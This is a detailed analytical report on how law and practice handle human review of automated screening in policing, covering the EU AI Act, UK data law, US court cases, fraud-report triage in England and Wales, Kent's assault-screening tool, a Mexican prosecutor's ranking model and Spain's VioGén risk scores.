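
Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

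Police do not have to comply with these two articles yet. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the EU published an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The deadline for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III is now 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that law enforcement is among the postponed uses. Systems already on the market may get longer under a separate grace period.

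Annex III covers only some police tools. It lists polygraphs and similar tools, along with systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim or of offending, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during an investigation. Durham's HART model, which predicted reoffending, would be covered. A model that predicts whether police can solve a burglary would not obviously be covered unless it also evaluated evidence or profiled someone. The points tables of the 1970s would probably fall outside the Act entirely, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only follow rules written by people.

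Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can enforce the duty on automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that awareness is a state of mind, and a regulator that wants to impose a fine has to prove it was missing. One answer is that the Act only requires organisations to make awareness possible, for example through the system's design and a warning in the instructions. A regulator could then check only for the warning.

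The paper rejects that reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so an organisation that never checks whether its warning worked has not met the requirement. This seems the better reading, since a warning that leaves reviewers as deferential as before does nothing for the person affected. But it makes compliance harder to prove, because a reviewer can describe automation bias correctly in a training quiz and still follow a wrong recommendation afterwards. The paper recognises that awareness is meant to reduce the bias, which suggests that a regulator should examine reviewers' decisions rather than their knowledge. The Act does not specify how many wrong recommendations a reviewer must catch.

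### The United Kingdom

British law used to resemble Article 11. The original Part 3 of the Data Protection Act, *Law enforcement processing* (2018), barred police from taking a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that rule on 5 February 2026.

Police may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if asked. If a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or sex life, police also need the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. They can skip the safeguards where these would, for example, prejudice an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision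 as soon as reasonably practicable, with a person meaningfully involved.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

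The same section sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. On a literal reading, review by the sergeant who could only accept a decision would meet that standard.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gave its view of "meaningful" in a draft published in March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

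- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks; and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person must review the decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should keep a record of what that person did. In the ICO's example, a manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data before issuing a warning for lateness.

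Spot checks do not meet the standard, because the Act's wording applies to each decision separately and the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If a force fully investigated a random sample of its screened-out cases, it would learn what its filter was wrongly screening out, but the cases outside the sample would still not meet the standard. The force would have a better argument that a person was involved if someone glanced at every closure, even though it might learn nothing about the filter's errors that way.

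An earlier ICO text came closer to testing whether reviewers think for themselves. In 2019 the regulator advised organisations to monitor whether reviewers routinely agreed with an AI system. If they did, and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, their decisions might count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This approach is sensible because reviewers can agree often with a system and still assess its output properly. The organisation must then produce other evidence of that assessment, such as notes that mention facts the system did not have.

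Police have no settled guidance on any of this. The 2026 draft covers the UK GDPR, the general privacy law, and refers police to a separate guide. That guide, ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still describes the rule that Parliament replaced in February. Its standard for review is fairly strict. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must analyse it carefully and consider all the available input and output data, which must amount to more than "a token review". The reviewer in the earlier example, with 2.4 minutes per crime report, would struggle to do that.

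The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code later in the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### American courts

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so the law comes largely from state statutes and individual court cases. California's race-blind charging law, for example, controls what prosecutors see when they first consider a charge. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court set two requirements for using COMPAS risk scores at sentencing. The report containing the score must carry written warnings, including that the developer of COMPAS keeps its method secret and that the score is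 based on data about groups. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The evidence of human review is therefore the judge's own statement of reasons. A judge who had relied heavily on the score could still cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record afterwards, and an appeal court would find it hard to detect that reliance. *Loomis* remains the law in Wisconsin and does not bind courts in other states.

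Florida courts have considered a process closer to criminal case screening, although it involved traffic citations for running red lights rather than criminal charges. A company's staff, not an algorithm, did the initial filtering, and a person then handled the remaining cases with a click. Two appeal courts reached opposite results.

The city of Hollywood paid American Traffic Solutions to run its red light cameras. Company staff watched the footage and sent a case to a city officer only if they believed they saw a violation. The officer clicked "Accept", and the company printed and mailed the notice. If the owner did not resolve the matter, the company sent a citation with the officer's badge number and a computer-generated signature, according to *New Red Light Camera Case Stops More than Just Traffic*, by the law firm Rumberger.

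In 2014 an appeal court ruled for Eric Arem, who had challenged his red-light camera citation, because the city could not give a private company its legal authority to issue citations. Local 10's *Ruling puts brakes on red-light cameras in most Fla. cities* (2014) reports the judges' finding that "for all practical purposes" the company decided which cases the officer got to review. The judges treated this selection as part of the decision, which European tests of human involvement mostly do not do.

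Two years later, in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez*, another Florida appeal court upheld a similar programme. It distinguished Hollywood's programme, where it thought the company had unfettered discretion. Aventura gave the company written guidelines, and the company sent close calls to the police. An identified officer then carried out a "full, professional review", took responsibility for the decision and did "not merely acquiesce" in the company's view.

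Florida's Supreme Court took the case to decide what "review" meant in the state's red-light camera statute. In May 2018 it unanimously sided with the city of Aventura. The public radio station WUSF (2018) reported that, under the ruling, a city may use a contractor to review images if a city officer makes the final decision on the citation.

The instruction about close calls deserves more attention than the click. It in effect set a low threshold, since the company withheld only the images it was confident about and left the doubtful ones to the officer. A police force could give the same instruction to a screening algorithm. However, the appeal court's test has a weakness, because "does not merely acquiesce" describes the right attitude but not how to detect it. The court did not make approval depend on how often officers rejected the company's selections or how long they spent on each.

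### Cases that nobody sees

Arem and Jimenez could go to court because they had received citations. No driver would complain about footage that the company had wrongly discarded. In criminal cases there is often a victim with reason to complain, but the rules on human review give victims much less than they give suspects.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a person see a report before software closes it? |
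|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | No, because police work on crime falls outside the GDPR |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | In force through national laws | Possibly, if closure significantly affects the victim and no law authorises automation |
| Passenger Name Record Directive | In force | No, because staff review only matches |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not applicable to police uses until 2 December 2027 | No, because someone must oversee the system but need not read every file |
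| UK rules for police | In force since 5 February 2026 | Usually not, with a possible exception where closure relies on sensitive data |
| *Loomis* and *Jimenez* | Binding in Wisconsin and Florida respectively | No, because they concern sentences and citations |

The uncertain entries depend on whether closing a report is a decision about the victim. Victims can be data subjects, the legal term for people whose personal data an organisation uses. Article 11 covers a decision that "significantly affects" a data subject, and those words do not exclude victims. The British wording is narrower because the effect must be adverse. A person whose stalker remains free because software closed the report could make a strong case under either text, but the owner of a stolen bicycle would find that harder.

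The ICO's approach to other sectors supports the victim's argument. Its *What is ADM?* (2026) says that a hospital makes automated decisions about patients when it sorts them by predicted urgency without meaningful human involvement. The regulator also found that many employers who use automated recruitment tools are probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. A rejected job applicant is in a similar position to a victim whose report goes unread, because no person looked at either case before the process ended.

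But the hospital evaluates the patient, and the employer evaluates the applicant. A points table for burglary evaluates the evidence against an unknown burglar, and the victim's data may hardly matter. The ICO's draft also says software is not making its own decision when it applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A police force could make the same argument about a checklist that closes any report without a suspect, witness or camera footage. The argument would be weaker for a statistical model that weighs the victim's account.

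Even a victim who won on all these points would gain little under the British rules, because the safeguards mostly apply after the decision. The force would have to tell the victim that software had closed the case and have a person look at it on request, but in most cases nobody would have to read the report before the closure. The main exception is for sensitive data. If software closed a rape report partly on the basis of information about the victim's health or sex life, the force would need explicit consent or legal authority unless a person had been meaningfully involved beforehand.

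Victims have some rights outside data protection law. The EU's Victims' Rights Directive gives them a right to have a decision not to prosecute reviewed, whether or not software played a part. In England and Wales, the police scheme for such reviews generally applies only where officers have identified and interviewed a suspect, so it does not help with reports closed at initial screening or with the fraud reports that no person reads. Victims are in the weakest position in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973) that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else.

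## Records of screening systems: which cases a person ever sees

Most of the rules on human review allow police to close a report that nobody has read. Some agencies have published figures that show how often this happens. They give the number of reports received, the number the software passed to a person, and the number that person sent on. The fullest figures cover fraud reports in England and Wales, minor assaults in Kent and a prosecutor's office in Mexico.

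### Fraud reports: the score and the rules

In April 2013 a national service called Action Fraud became the place to report fraud in England and Wales. It also took reports of "cyber-dependent" crimes, meaning attacks on computers themselves, such as hacking. Action Fraud had no power to investigate and passed reports to the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, where staff called crime reviewers decided which ones to send to a police force.

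Action Fraud recorded far too many reports for reviewers to read. Scholes (2018), in *The scale and drivers of attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime*, studied the 115,991 crimes it recorded between April and September 2013. About 51,000 of them (44%) reached a reviewer. The other 65,000 went no further unless the software linked them to a case that had reached a reviewer.

The software first linked reports that had something in common, such as a bank account number or a suspect's name, into networks. It then applied a scoring matrix, a points table similar in principle to those American researchers devised for burglary in the 1970s. A report scored higher if it contained details that might lead to a suspect, such as a bank account, a telephone number or a vehicle registration. Cases that reached the threshold went into a queue for a reviewer.

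The bureau also had "manual review" rules, which the software applied automatically. These picked out cases that might matter even without good leads. Cases qualified if the loss was at least £100,000, or £500 for computer misuse, or if they involved certain types of crime, such as pension liberation fraud, in which criminals persuade people to take out their pension savings early. The bureau added cyber-dependent crimes to the rules because the matrix, which it had designed for fraud, was poor at scoring them.

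Most of the cases that reviewers read came from the rules, but most of the cases they sent on came from the score:

| How the case reached a reviewer | Share of reviewed cases | Share of these sent on | Sent on, as a share of all reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring matrix | 25% | 56% | 14% |
| Manual-review rules | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Could not be matched to either | 15% | Not given | 0% to 15% |
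| All reviewed cases | 100% | | 17% to 32% |

Scholes concluded that the matrix was much better than the rules at finding viable cases, and that reviewers were spending a lot of time on cases that were not viable. Cyber-dependent crimes were the clearest example, as reviewers read 780 in the study's sample and sent on fewer than 1%. However, the bureau had written some of the rules to find serious harm rather than good leads. It may be right for a person to read a report of £150,000 lost to an untraceable caller, even though the police will probably never make an arrest.

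The last row of the table conflicts with another figure in the same study, which puts the share of reviewed cases sent on at about 41%. Even if reviewers had sent on every unmatched case, the total would be only 32%. The chapter that gives the two routes does not reconcile the figures, but the way the researchers drew their sample may explain much of the gap. Cyber-dependent crimes were 11% of all reports, so a proportional sample would have included 275 of them. The researchers included 880 to have enough to analyse. Because reviewers rejected nearly all of these, the extra cases pulled down the share sent on.

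A rough correction assumes that 44% of all reported crimes reached a reviewer and that the cyber-dependent ones all came through the rules. Reducing the cyber-dependent crimes to their true proportion raises the share sent on from 17% to about 25%, or to about 47% if every unmatched case went to the police. The reported 41% is therefore possible only if reviewers sent on nearly three-quarters of the unmatched cases. Some of those may have been sent as part of a network, which could happen even if a report failed both tests. Poor records could also explain some of the gap, because 56% of reviewed cases had no entry in the system where reviewers were supposed to note what they had done.

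### Viable reports below the threshold

In focus groups, the reviewers said the matrix generally picked the right cases, but they believed it was also holding back good ones that they could have developed and sent to a police force.

One desk responded by reading every case that scored zero or above. This created a considerable backlog, and reviewers worried that delays made it harder to recover victims' money. The desk had lowered its threshold without gaining any reading time, so some viable cases that the filter would have hidden were now waiting in a queue.

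The reviewers' suspicion was reasonable, because the score depended on how someone had filled in a form. In about 5% of the sampled reports, a detail that should have earned points, such as the suspect's bank account or telephone number, was in the free-text box instead of its proper field, so the report scored too low. A person would have seen the detail at once, but people read only the reports that scored highly enough or met one of the rules. Scholes could not calculate how many viable cases the bureau lost this way.

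Other errors began with the form. A victim who found the suspect's bank details a week later could add them only as free text, which did not change the score. Call handlers had to accept reports from people who didn't have their information ready, because suggesting that a caller ring back later could count against the handler in an audit. Victims had to choose a category for the fraud, and reviewers often found cases under "any other fraud" that belonged elsewhere. If a victim put a pension fraud in that category, the rule for pension frauds would miss it.

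Victims could tick a box to say they felt vulnerable, for example because fraudsters regularly targeted them, but neither the score nor the rules used this answer. A reviewer might notice that a victim needed help, but only if the report had passed the screening for some other reason.

The cases that came in under the rules give a very rough idea of what the unread reports contained. Many of them had presumably fallen short of the scoring threshold, yet reviewers found one in twenty worth sending on. At that rate, the 65,000 unread crimes would have included about 3,250 viable ones. The true number could easily be higher, because the rules brought in many hopeless cyber-dependent crimes, which lowered the rate. It could also be lower, because people who lose £100,000 may provide more evidence than people who lose £50. A random sample of the unread reports would have given a much better estimate.

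### "Those may not be reviewed by a person"

The bureau later replaced this system with one that took more account of urgency and vulnerability. Which?'s *scam victims ignored by police fraud reporting system*, an investigation by the British consumer organisation, describes the new scores. One measured how quickly a network of linked reports was growing, and another measured the victim's vulnerability, including whether they had been a victim before and how badly the loss affected their finances. The software also searched for words connected with suicide, mental health or terrorism. The bureau's head of fraud denied that anything automatically separated out losses above £100,000.

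Which? asked the City of London Police, which ran both Action Fraud and the bureau, whether a person read every report. Commander Karen Baxter was not sure, but said that reviewers eventually looked at the "vast majority" of the remaining reports. The force later confirmed in a statement that a minority of cases clearly could not progress and that "those may not be reviewed by a person". Its example was a report with no details of the suspect, the bank account or the circumstances.

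The statement gave no figure for this minority. It was also based on the assumption that a report without those details had no viable leads, although the victim might have left them out. Which? noted that people often fill in the form in a panic after losing their savings. The police said reviewers sometimes contacted victims to ask for missing details, but a reviewer could do this only after seeing the report.

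Baxter defended the software by saying that Action Fraud received 800,000 contacts a year, and that reading them all manually would delay the urgent ones, including frauds still under way when reported. This is a good reason to let an algorithm decide which reports people read first, but a weaker reason for never reading the rest. Even Baxter said the later review did happen, only more slowly.

One police force in southern England effectively checked the rejections itself. Every month Action Fraud sent it a spreadsheet with basic details of about 600 to 650 frauds that local people had reported. The bureau sent the force only about ten cases a month, fewer than 2%, in enough detail to investigate. From April 2019 the force's staff telephoned everyone on the spreadsheet to offer advice and support.

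In 2018 a retired police officer working with the same force spoke to one of these victims, who had lost thousands of pounds from a bank account while away from home. The officer suspected someone with access to the house. Some of the spending was in local shops, where cameras might have recorded who used the card. The force learned that the case had not met Action Fraud's threshold. The victim then reported it locally, and police arrested the person the officer had suspected.

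The important facts came out in conversation, so a reviewer who saw only the original report might have made the same mistake as the filter and rejected it. One case is not enough to tell how often the filter made such mistakes, and an arrest does not prove guilt.

Reports could also go unread because of a technical fault. Computer Weekly's *Know Fraud database became backlog dump* describes how a system update removed or disabled some rules and caused the database to reject many reports. Inspectors found that up to 6,500 fraud and cybercrime cases were being held back in July 2019. The police said they were monitoring quarantined reports to give priority to vulnerable victims. A security check had held these reports back, regardless of how promising they were.

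By 2021, Action Fraud was telling victims that it triaged reports to find those with the highest risk, threat or harm, and that experienced reviewers then looked for definite lines of enquiry in the triaged reports (Action Fraud, 2021). As in 2013, the reviewers started from a list that had already been narrowed.

### The replacement, Report Fraud

The City of London Police replaced Action Fraud with Report Fraud on 4 December 2025, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Report Fraud* (2025). The new service's analysis system had already been running for about a year. The Record's *As fraud surges, UK prepares to replace its broken reporting service* identifies it as Foundry, a data platform made by the American company Palantir. Officers cannot assess every report themselves, so Foundry automatically analyses and compares the evidence people submit. The bureau uses the results to spot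 patterns and send packages of intelligence to investigators.

Report Fraud could correct some of the old system's faults. It is designed to collect evidence, which Action Fraud's form did not accept. Comparing evidence across reports may also reveal a network worth investigating, even if each report looks weak by itself. Cavaglieri writes in *Report Fraud* that all police forces will have access to the new system. A local officer may therefore be able to find a case that the bureau did not send.

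How the system chooses cases is much less clear. The Record describes automatic comparison but gives no scoring factors, threshold or rule about which reports a person must read. The government's guide for the public, Stop! Think Fraud's *What happens after you report fraud?*, says that the bureau identifies which lines of enquiry to pursue and passes the details to local forces. The Record reported in a later article that the launch campaign used the slogan "Every Report Counts", but a report can count by adding to a pattern in the data without anyone reading it.

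The latest figures come from the old service. Police forces received 50,715 fraud offences for investigation in the year to March 2025, and 5,530 of these led to a charge or summons. Cavaglieri gives the first figure as 4% of recorded offences. In 2013 the share was about 18% of reported crimes: 44% reached a reviewer, and 41% of those went further. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the 2013 study left out offences that banks and other companies recorded through the industry bodies Cifas and UK Finance, while the 4% is a share of 1.2 million offences that include them.

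Action Fraud itself took 302,280 reports in the year to June 2025. If all the cases sent to police had come from reports like these, the share sent would be about 17%, almost the same as in 2013. This figure is approximate because the two periods do not match exactly and some cases may have come from industry, but it suggests that the filter had not become much stricter in twelve years.

### Minor assaults in Kent

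Kent Police designed a system in which a person looks at every case and some rejections get a second look. The force began using its Evidence-Based Investigative Tool, or EBIT, across the county in January 2018. The tool excluded domestic abuse and hate crime and covered minor assaults and public order offences. Reports of these minor assaults and public order offences had doubled in five years across England and Wales, while the number solved had hardly changed.

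After a preliminary investigation, a member of staff in the control room reads the file and answers eight questions:

- Does the victim support a prosecution?
- Is there a named suspect?
- Is there a cooperative witness?
- Is there camera footage that could serve as evidence?
- Is there evidence from police officers?
- Is there forensic evidence?
- Is the case connected to others?
- Did someone report the crime within 28 days?

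A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1. The model is based on 1,004 cases from 2016, of which police had solved 482. A recent report with none of the other seven factors scores 0.01. If the victim supports a prosecution and there is a named suspect, the score rises to 0.67. A score of 0.5 or above triggers a recommendation to send the case for further investigation.

Who had reported a case and whether the victim had been drinking also helped to predict whether police would solve it. Kent left both out, which made the model slightly less accurate, because it did not think police should treat drunk victims differently from sober ones or favour some people's reports over others'.

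If the score is low, the software displays a second set of questions about the public interest. These cover whether the victim has suffered repeated crimes, whether the suspect was in a position of trust, and whether a named suspect has a criminal record or is on bail. Some answers send the case to a supervisor on their own, while others do so only in pairs. If the answers don't trigger a review, the software recommends closing the case unless new evidence appears.

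The supervisor checks rejections only in the low-scoring cases that the second set of questions picks out. Nobody above the control room looks at the others, so they depend on the first member of staff, who has at least read the file and might notice something the questions leave out.

The software stores the score but does not show it to the person answering the questions, so a number such as 0.03 cannot influence how they describe the case. However, a case scoring 0.49 and a case scoring 0.01 can both lead to the same advice to close, although the first came close to a different result and deserves more thought. Supervisors do consider the score, so they can tell the two apart.

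### One solvable assault in five

Kent tested the model on 931 further cases from 2016. Police had dealt with these before the tool existed, so the force knew which ones had ended in a detection, meaning a charge, a caution or another formal sanction. The model would have sent 289 cases for investigation, and 39% of those had led to a detection. It would have rejected 26 cases that police had in fact solved. The full results can be worked out from these figures:

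| | Solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would investigate | 113 | 176 | 289 |
| Model would not investigate | 26 | 616 | 642 |
| Total | 139 | 792 | 931 |

Kent reported an error rate of about 3%, dividing the 26 missed cases by all 931 cases. But police never solved 792 of those cases, so they could not have been missed detections. Of the 139 cases that police did solve, the model missed 26, or about 19%. Eck's 6% error rate for burglaries probably has the same problem.

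Kent's claim that the model correctly forecast 97% of the cases that would not be solved is also hard to match to the table. The model rejected 616 of the 792 unsolved cases, or 78%. When it predicted that police would not solve a case, it was right 96% of the time. The 97% appears to come from subtracting the 3% error rate from 100%.

The model was still useful, because it would have cut investigations by more than two-thirds while keeping 81% of the detections. A force that could not investigate everything might reasonably accept losing the rest, especially for offences that usually cause little harm. But a chief constable's choice of threshold may depend on whether they hear "3%" or "one in five". Kent kept the threshold at 0.5 and noted that a force could lower it to miss fewer solvable cases.

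The 19% may also be too low, because the test counted a case as solvable only if police had solved it in 2016. Some of the 616 cases that the model correctly rejected by this measure might have been solved if an officer had spent longer on them. The model learned from what Kent had solved with the effort it was then making.

### EBIT in live use

Staff used the tool 7,947 times in the first half of 2018, and it sent 3,427 cases, or 43%, for further investigation. Police solved 175 of these, or 5%, compared with 39% of the cases the model selected in the test.

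The figures alone do not explain such a large fall. Staff may have answered the questions more generously than the detectives who coded the test cases, which would fit with the rise in the share sent for investigation from 31% to 43%. Investigators may also have had less time, or the mix of cases may have changed. The scores still ranked cases sensibly, and those above 0.9 had a detection rate of over 10%. But a force that expected to solve two in every five selected cases would have solved far fewer.

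Because of selective labels, the live figures give no new estimate of how many solvable cases the tool missed. The tool did not send the other 4,520 cases straight to an investigator, and Kent could have obtained one only by investigating a random sample of the cases marked for closure.

Police solved a small number of the cases that the tool had not selected. In most of these, someone had reopened the file after new evidence turned up, such as camera footage or a suspect's name. Only a small minority were pursued because of the public-interest questions and the human judgement that followed.

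Supervisors could have reviewed closures carefully and still produced that low number, because an accurate score would have left few solvable cases for them to find. The step also had purposes besides detections, such as sending repeatedly victimised people to support services, and this work would not be included in the detection figures. Judging the supervisors' work would require knowing how many cases they received and what they decided in each.

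### Ranked lists at the FBI and in Zacatecas

In principle, a person can read every case in a queue. The FBI's tip line in the United States gives each tip a priority score, and the FBI says that a person assesses every tip. If so, a low score delays a tip but does not exclude it. Even so, a warning that a neighbour is planning an attack tomorrow is of little use if an analyst reads it three days later. A record of waiting times at each score level would be more informative than the assurance that someone reads every tip.

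In the Mexican state of Zacatecas, the prosecutor's office has tried ranking cases from both ends. It had 234,000 files in its system by August 2024, and about 55,000 from earlier years were still open. An average of 1,831 new cases arrived each month, while the office formally closed 746 and resolved another 217 by other means, such as settlements. On those figures, the backlog was growing by almost 870 cases a month.

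In *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance*, Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues (2026) describe a model they built with the office for its intake unit. Each week the model ranks the unit's open cases by how likely they are to be "finalized" within six months. The top 300 go on a list for staff, who can ignore it. In tests on past data, an average of 222 of the 300 listed cases (74%) were finalized within six months. A random list would have had about 77, and ranking cases by how often similar crimes had closed in the past did no better than chance.

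A case counts as "finalized" here if prosecutors transfer it to another unit or close it because they can do nothing more. A victim might see a transfer as progress and a closure as the end of the case. The 74% measures how well the model predicts that a case will leave the unit, whatever happens to it afterwards.

It also does not show that the list helps. The model relies mostly on recent activity, and its best single predictor is how many times a transfer has restarted the case in the past year, so it may be picking out cases that are already moving and would have finished without extra attention. A prosecutor might do more good by reading a case that has stalled because nobody made one phone call, but this model would probably rank that case low.

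Sobrino and colleagues designed a trial to test whether the list makes a difference. Each week for six weeks, the model would select the 600 cases most likely to finish. Half, chosen at random, would go on the prosecutors' list, and the rest would follow the normal process. After six months, the researchers would compare how many of the roughly 1,800 cases in each group had finished and how long they had taken. The paper, dated January 2026, reports no results. It mostly describes the trial as planned, although one passage calls it ongoing.

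The trial's main outcomes are the number of cases finished and the time they took, so even a successful result would not show whether prosecutors were reviewing cases properly. If prosecutors closed listed cases after a quick glance because the computer had marked them as nearly finished, the results would show an improvement. Someone would have to reread a sample of the closed files to find out whether the closures were justified.

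The system also produces a weekly list of the about 1,000 cases ranked least likely to finish, and checks which of them may have passed the legal time limit for prosecution. The limit depends on the exact offence, which the database does not record, so the system estimates the limit from the average penalty for that type of crime. On average, 319 of the 1,000 cases appeared to be out of time.

It's unclear how much the model contributes to this result. In a random list of 1,000 cases, about 51 appear to be out of time according to a table in the paper, but about 230 according to the text. If the table is right, the model finds six times as many such cases as random selection would, but if the text is right, the improvement is much smaller and sorting the files by age might work nearly as well.

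Still, a person sees the lowest-ranked cases in this queue, while most queues leave such cases unread. A reviewer may find that a case is still within the time limit and needs work. But staff may also treat the estimate as a legal finding and close cases they could still prosecute. Sobrino and colleagues warn against this and plan to record what officials do with each flagged file, including whether they confirm that time has run out. Files in the middle of the ranking would appear on neither list and would depend on the office's ordinary process.

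### What the counts leave out

Counts like these are good evidence of whose cases a person reads, but much weaker evidence of how well that person reads them. In 2013, most fraud victims in England and Wales did not have their cases read by a person.

The fraud reviewers did not simply approve what the software gave them. They turned down 44% of the cases that had passed the scoring matrix and 95% of those that had come through the rules. But reviewers can also reject cases without much thought. The figures would be almost the same whether a reviewer read each of the 780 cyber-dependent crimes closely and found no leads, or rejected each one on seeing the word "hacking".

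Notes on the reasons for each decision would help separate the two, but the bureau often had none. Scholes found that when someone asked why a case had gone no further, staff might have to reread the report and guess. The decision records were also too incomplete for a proper analysis of what made reviewers send a case on.

The bureau did not know exactly how its own filter worked either. It had no accurate copy of the scoring matrix, and the one its contractor supplied on request was out of date, so the contractor had to extract the current version from the live system. Staff could look up the score of an individual case and change the threshold, but listing all the crimes with a particular score was difficult, so they could not easily have checked the cases just below the threshold to see what they were missing.

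Kent's system was much easier to check because it stored the hidden score and the answers behind it for every case, including the ones it advised closing. A second person could answer the eight questions again for a closed case and see whether the score changed. If the first member of staff had overlooked a witness, the second person would find the mistake by comparing the answers, without reopening the investigation.

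## How often reviewers depart from the algorithm, and why

An agency that stores both the algorithm's output and the final decision can calculate its override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. Spanish police officers changed about 5% of the risk scores in domestic violence cases. Bail judges in one American city overrode 18% of recommendations, and most of the sentencing judges a researcher interviewed in Pennsylvania ignored the state's tool. High agreement also occurs without an algorithm. Judges in Utah approve search warrants more often than Spanish officers accept their software's scores.

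### Risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate whether a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. When a woman goes to the police, an officer interviews her, looks at any other evidence and answers about 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon or has become more violent in the past six months. The software weighs the answers and gives a risk level, which until 2025 was one of five, from negligible to extreme. Police mostly make follow-up calls to women at the lower levels, and guard women at extreme risk around the clock. The official manual, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the assessment as a way of helping the officer decide.

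Officers accept the software's risk level about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in a New York Times investigation republished in The Star. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025) both trace the figure to a 2014 study, so it predates two major revisions of the system. The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that there were still no good answers about how police and others use the tool.

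Officers who think the danger is greater than the software's rating can raise the level by hand, according to AlgorithmWatch. Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2022) note in *Judging the algorithm* that police in the Basque Country, which has its own tool, can raise the level but not lower it. This rule protects women from an officer who would carelessly lower the level, but it also increases the agreement rate, because officers who think a level is too high cannot change it.

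Officers using VioGén have lowered the algorithm's risk level in at least one case. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the algorithm rated a woman's risk as low, but officers of the Civil Guard, a national police force, recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level, without making further inquiries. Spain's National High Court ruled against the Interior Ministry in September 2020 because the Civil Guard had given her poor protection.

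This appears to be the case of Stefany González Escarraman, which The Star also reported. In 2016 she told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the VioGén score and the husband's clean record, and about a month later her husband stabbed her to death. According to the newspaper, the software itself rated her risk as negligible. If the two cases are the same and the court's version is right, the officers overrode the algorithm and made its mistake worse, and the judge then relied on the level the officers had chosen.

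### Killings after a low score

The New York Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. Of these women, 55 had a risk level of negligible or low. The ministry objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that others were committed by a different partner from the one police had assessed.

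The 55 also need to be compared with the number of women at those levels. About 83% of active cases in 2024 were rated below medium risk, but women with those ratings made up only 56% of those killed. If the proportions were similar in earlier years, a woman rated medium or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower. The scores were therefore informative, even though most victims had low ones. The true difference in danger may be larger, because police gave more protection to women with higher scores.

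Killings are too rare to be a good test of the officers' reviews. By the ministry's count, about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported abuse since 2007 were later killed, and an officer reading a victim's file beforehand might have found nothing to set it apart from thousands of others. Repeat violence is much more common, and about 14% of women at low risk reported further harm. If officers had raised 5 of every 100 low scores, and chosen only women who would otherwise have been attacked again, they would still have missed nine of the 14. But a 14% risk may be what "low" is supposed to mean, and an officer would have to know something the questionnaire left out to pick out those 14 women.

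Much of the officer's judgement comes before the score. The officer decides how long to spend on the interview, which witnesses to call and whether an answer counts as a yes. A woman called Luz told the New York Times that she was repeatedly rated low risk because fear and shame kept her from telling police everything. She reached the extreme level only after a specialist lawyer helped her. If better answers raised her score, it went from low to extreme without anyone overriding the software. Similarly, an officer who asks few questions can get a low score and accept it, and the record will show that the officer agreed with the software.

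Officers also have practical reasons to leave a score unchanged. A police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, and a Civil Guard commander in Seville described about 20 new cases a day. Raising a woman's score to extreme risk commits colleagues to guarding her 24 hours a day.

### What changed in 2019 and 2025

In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, which estimates the risk that the man will kill. According to AlgorithmWatch, this calculation can raise the risk level automatically, and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after the change. Because the software now made some of the increases that officers would previously have had to make by hand, the agreement rate could have risen without any change in how carefully officers review.

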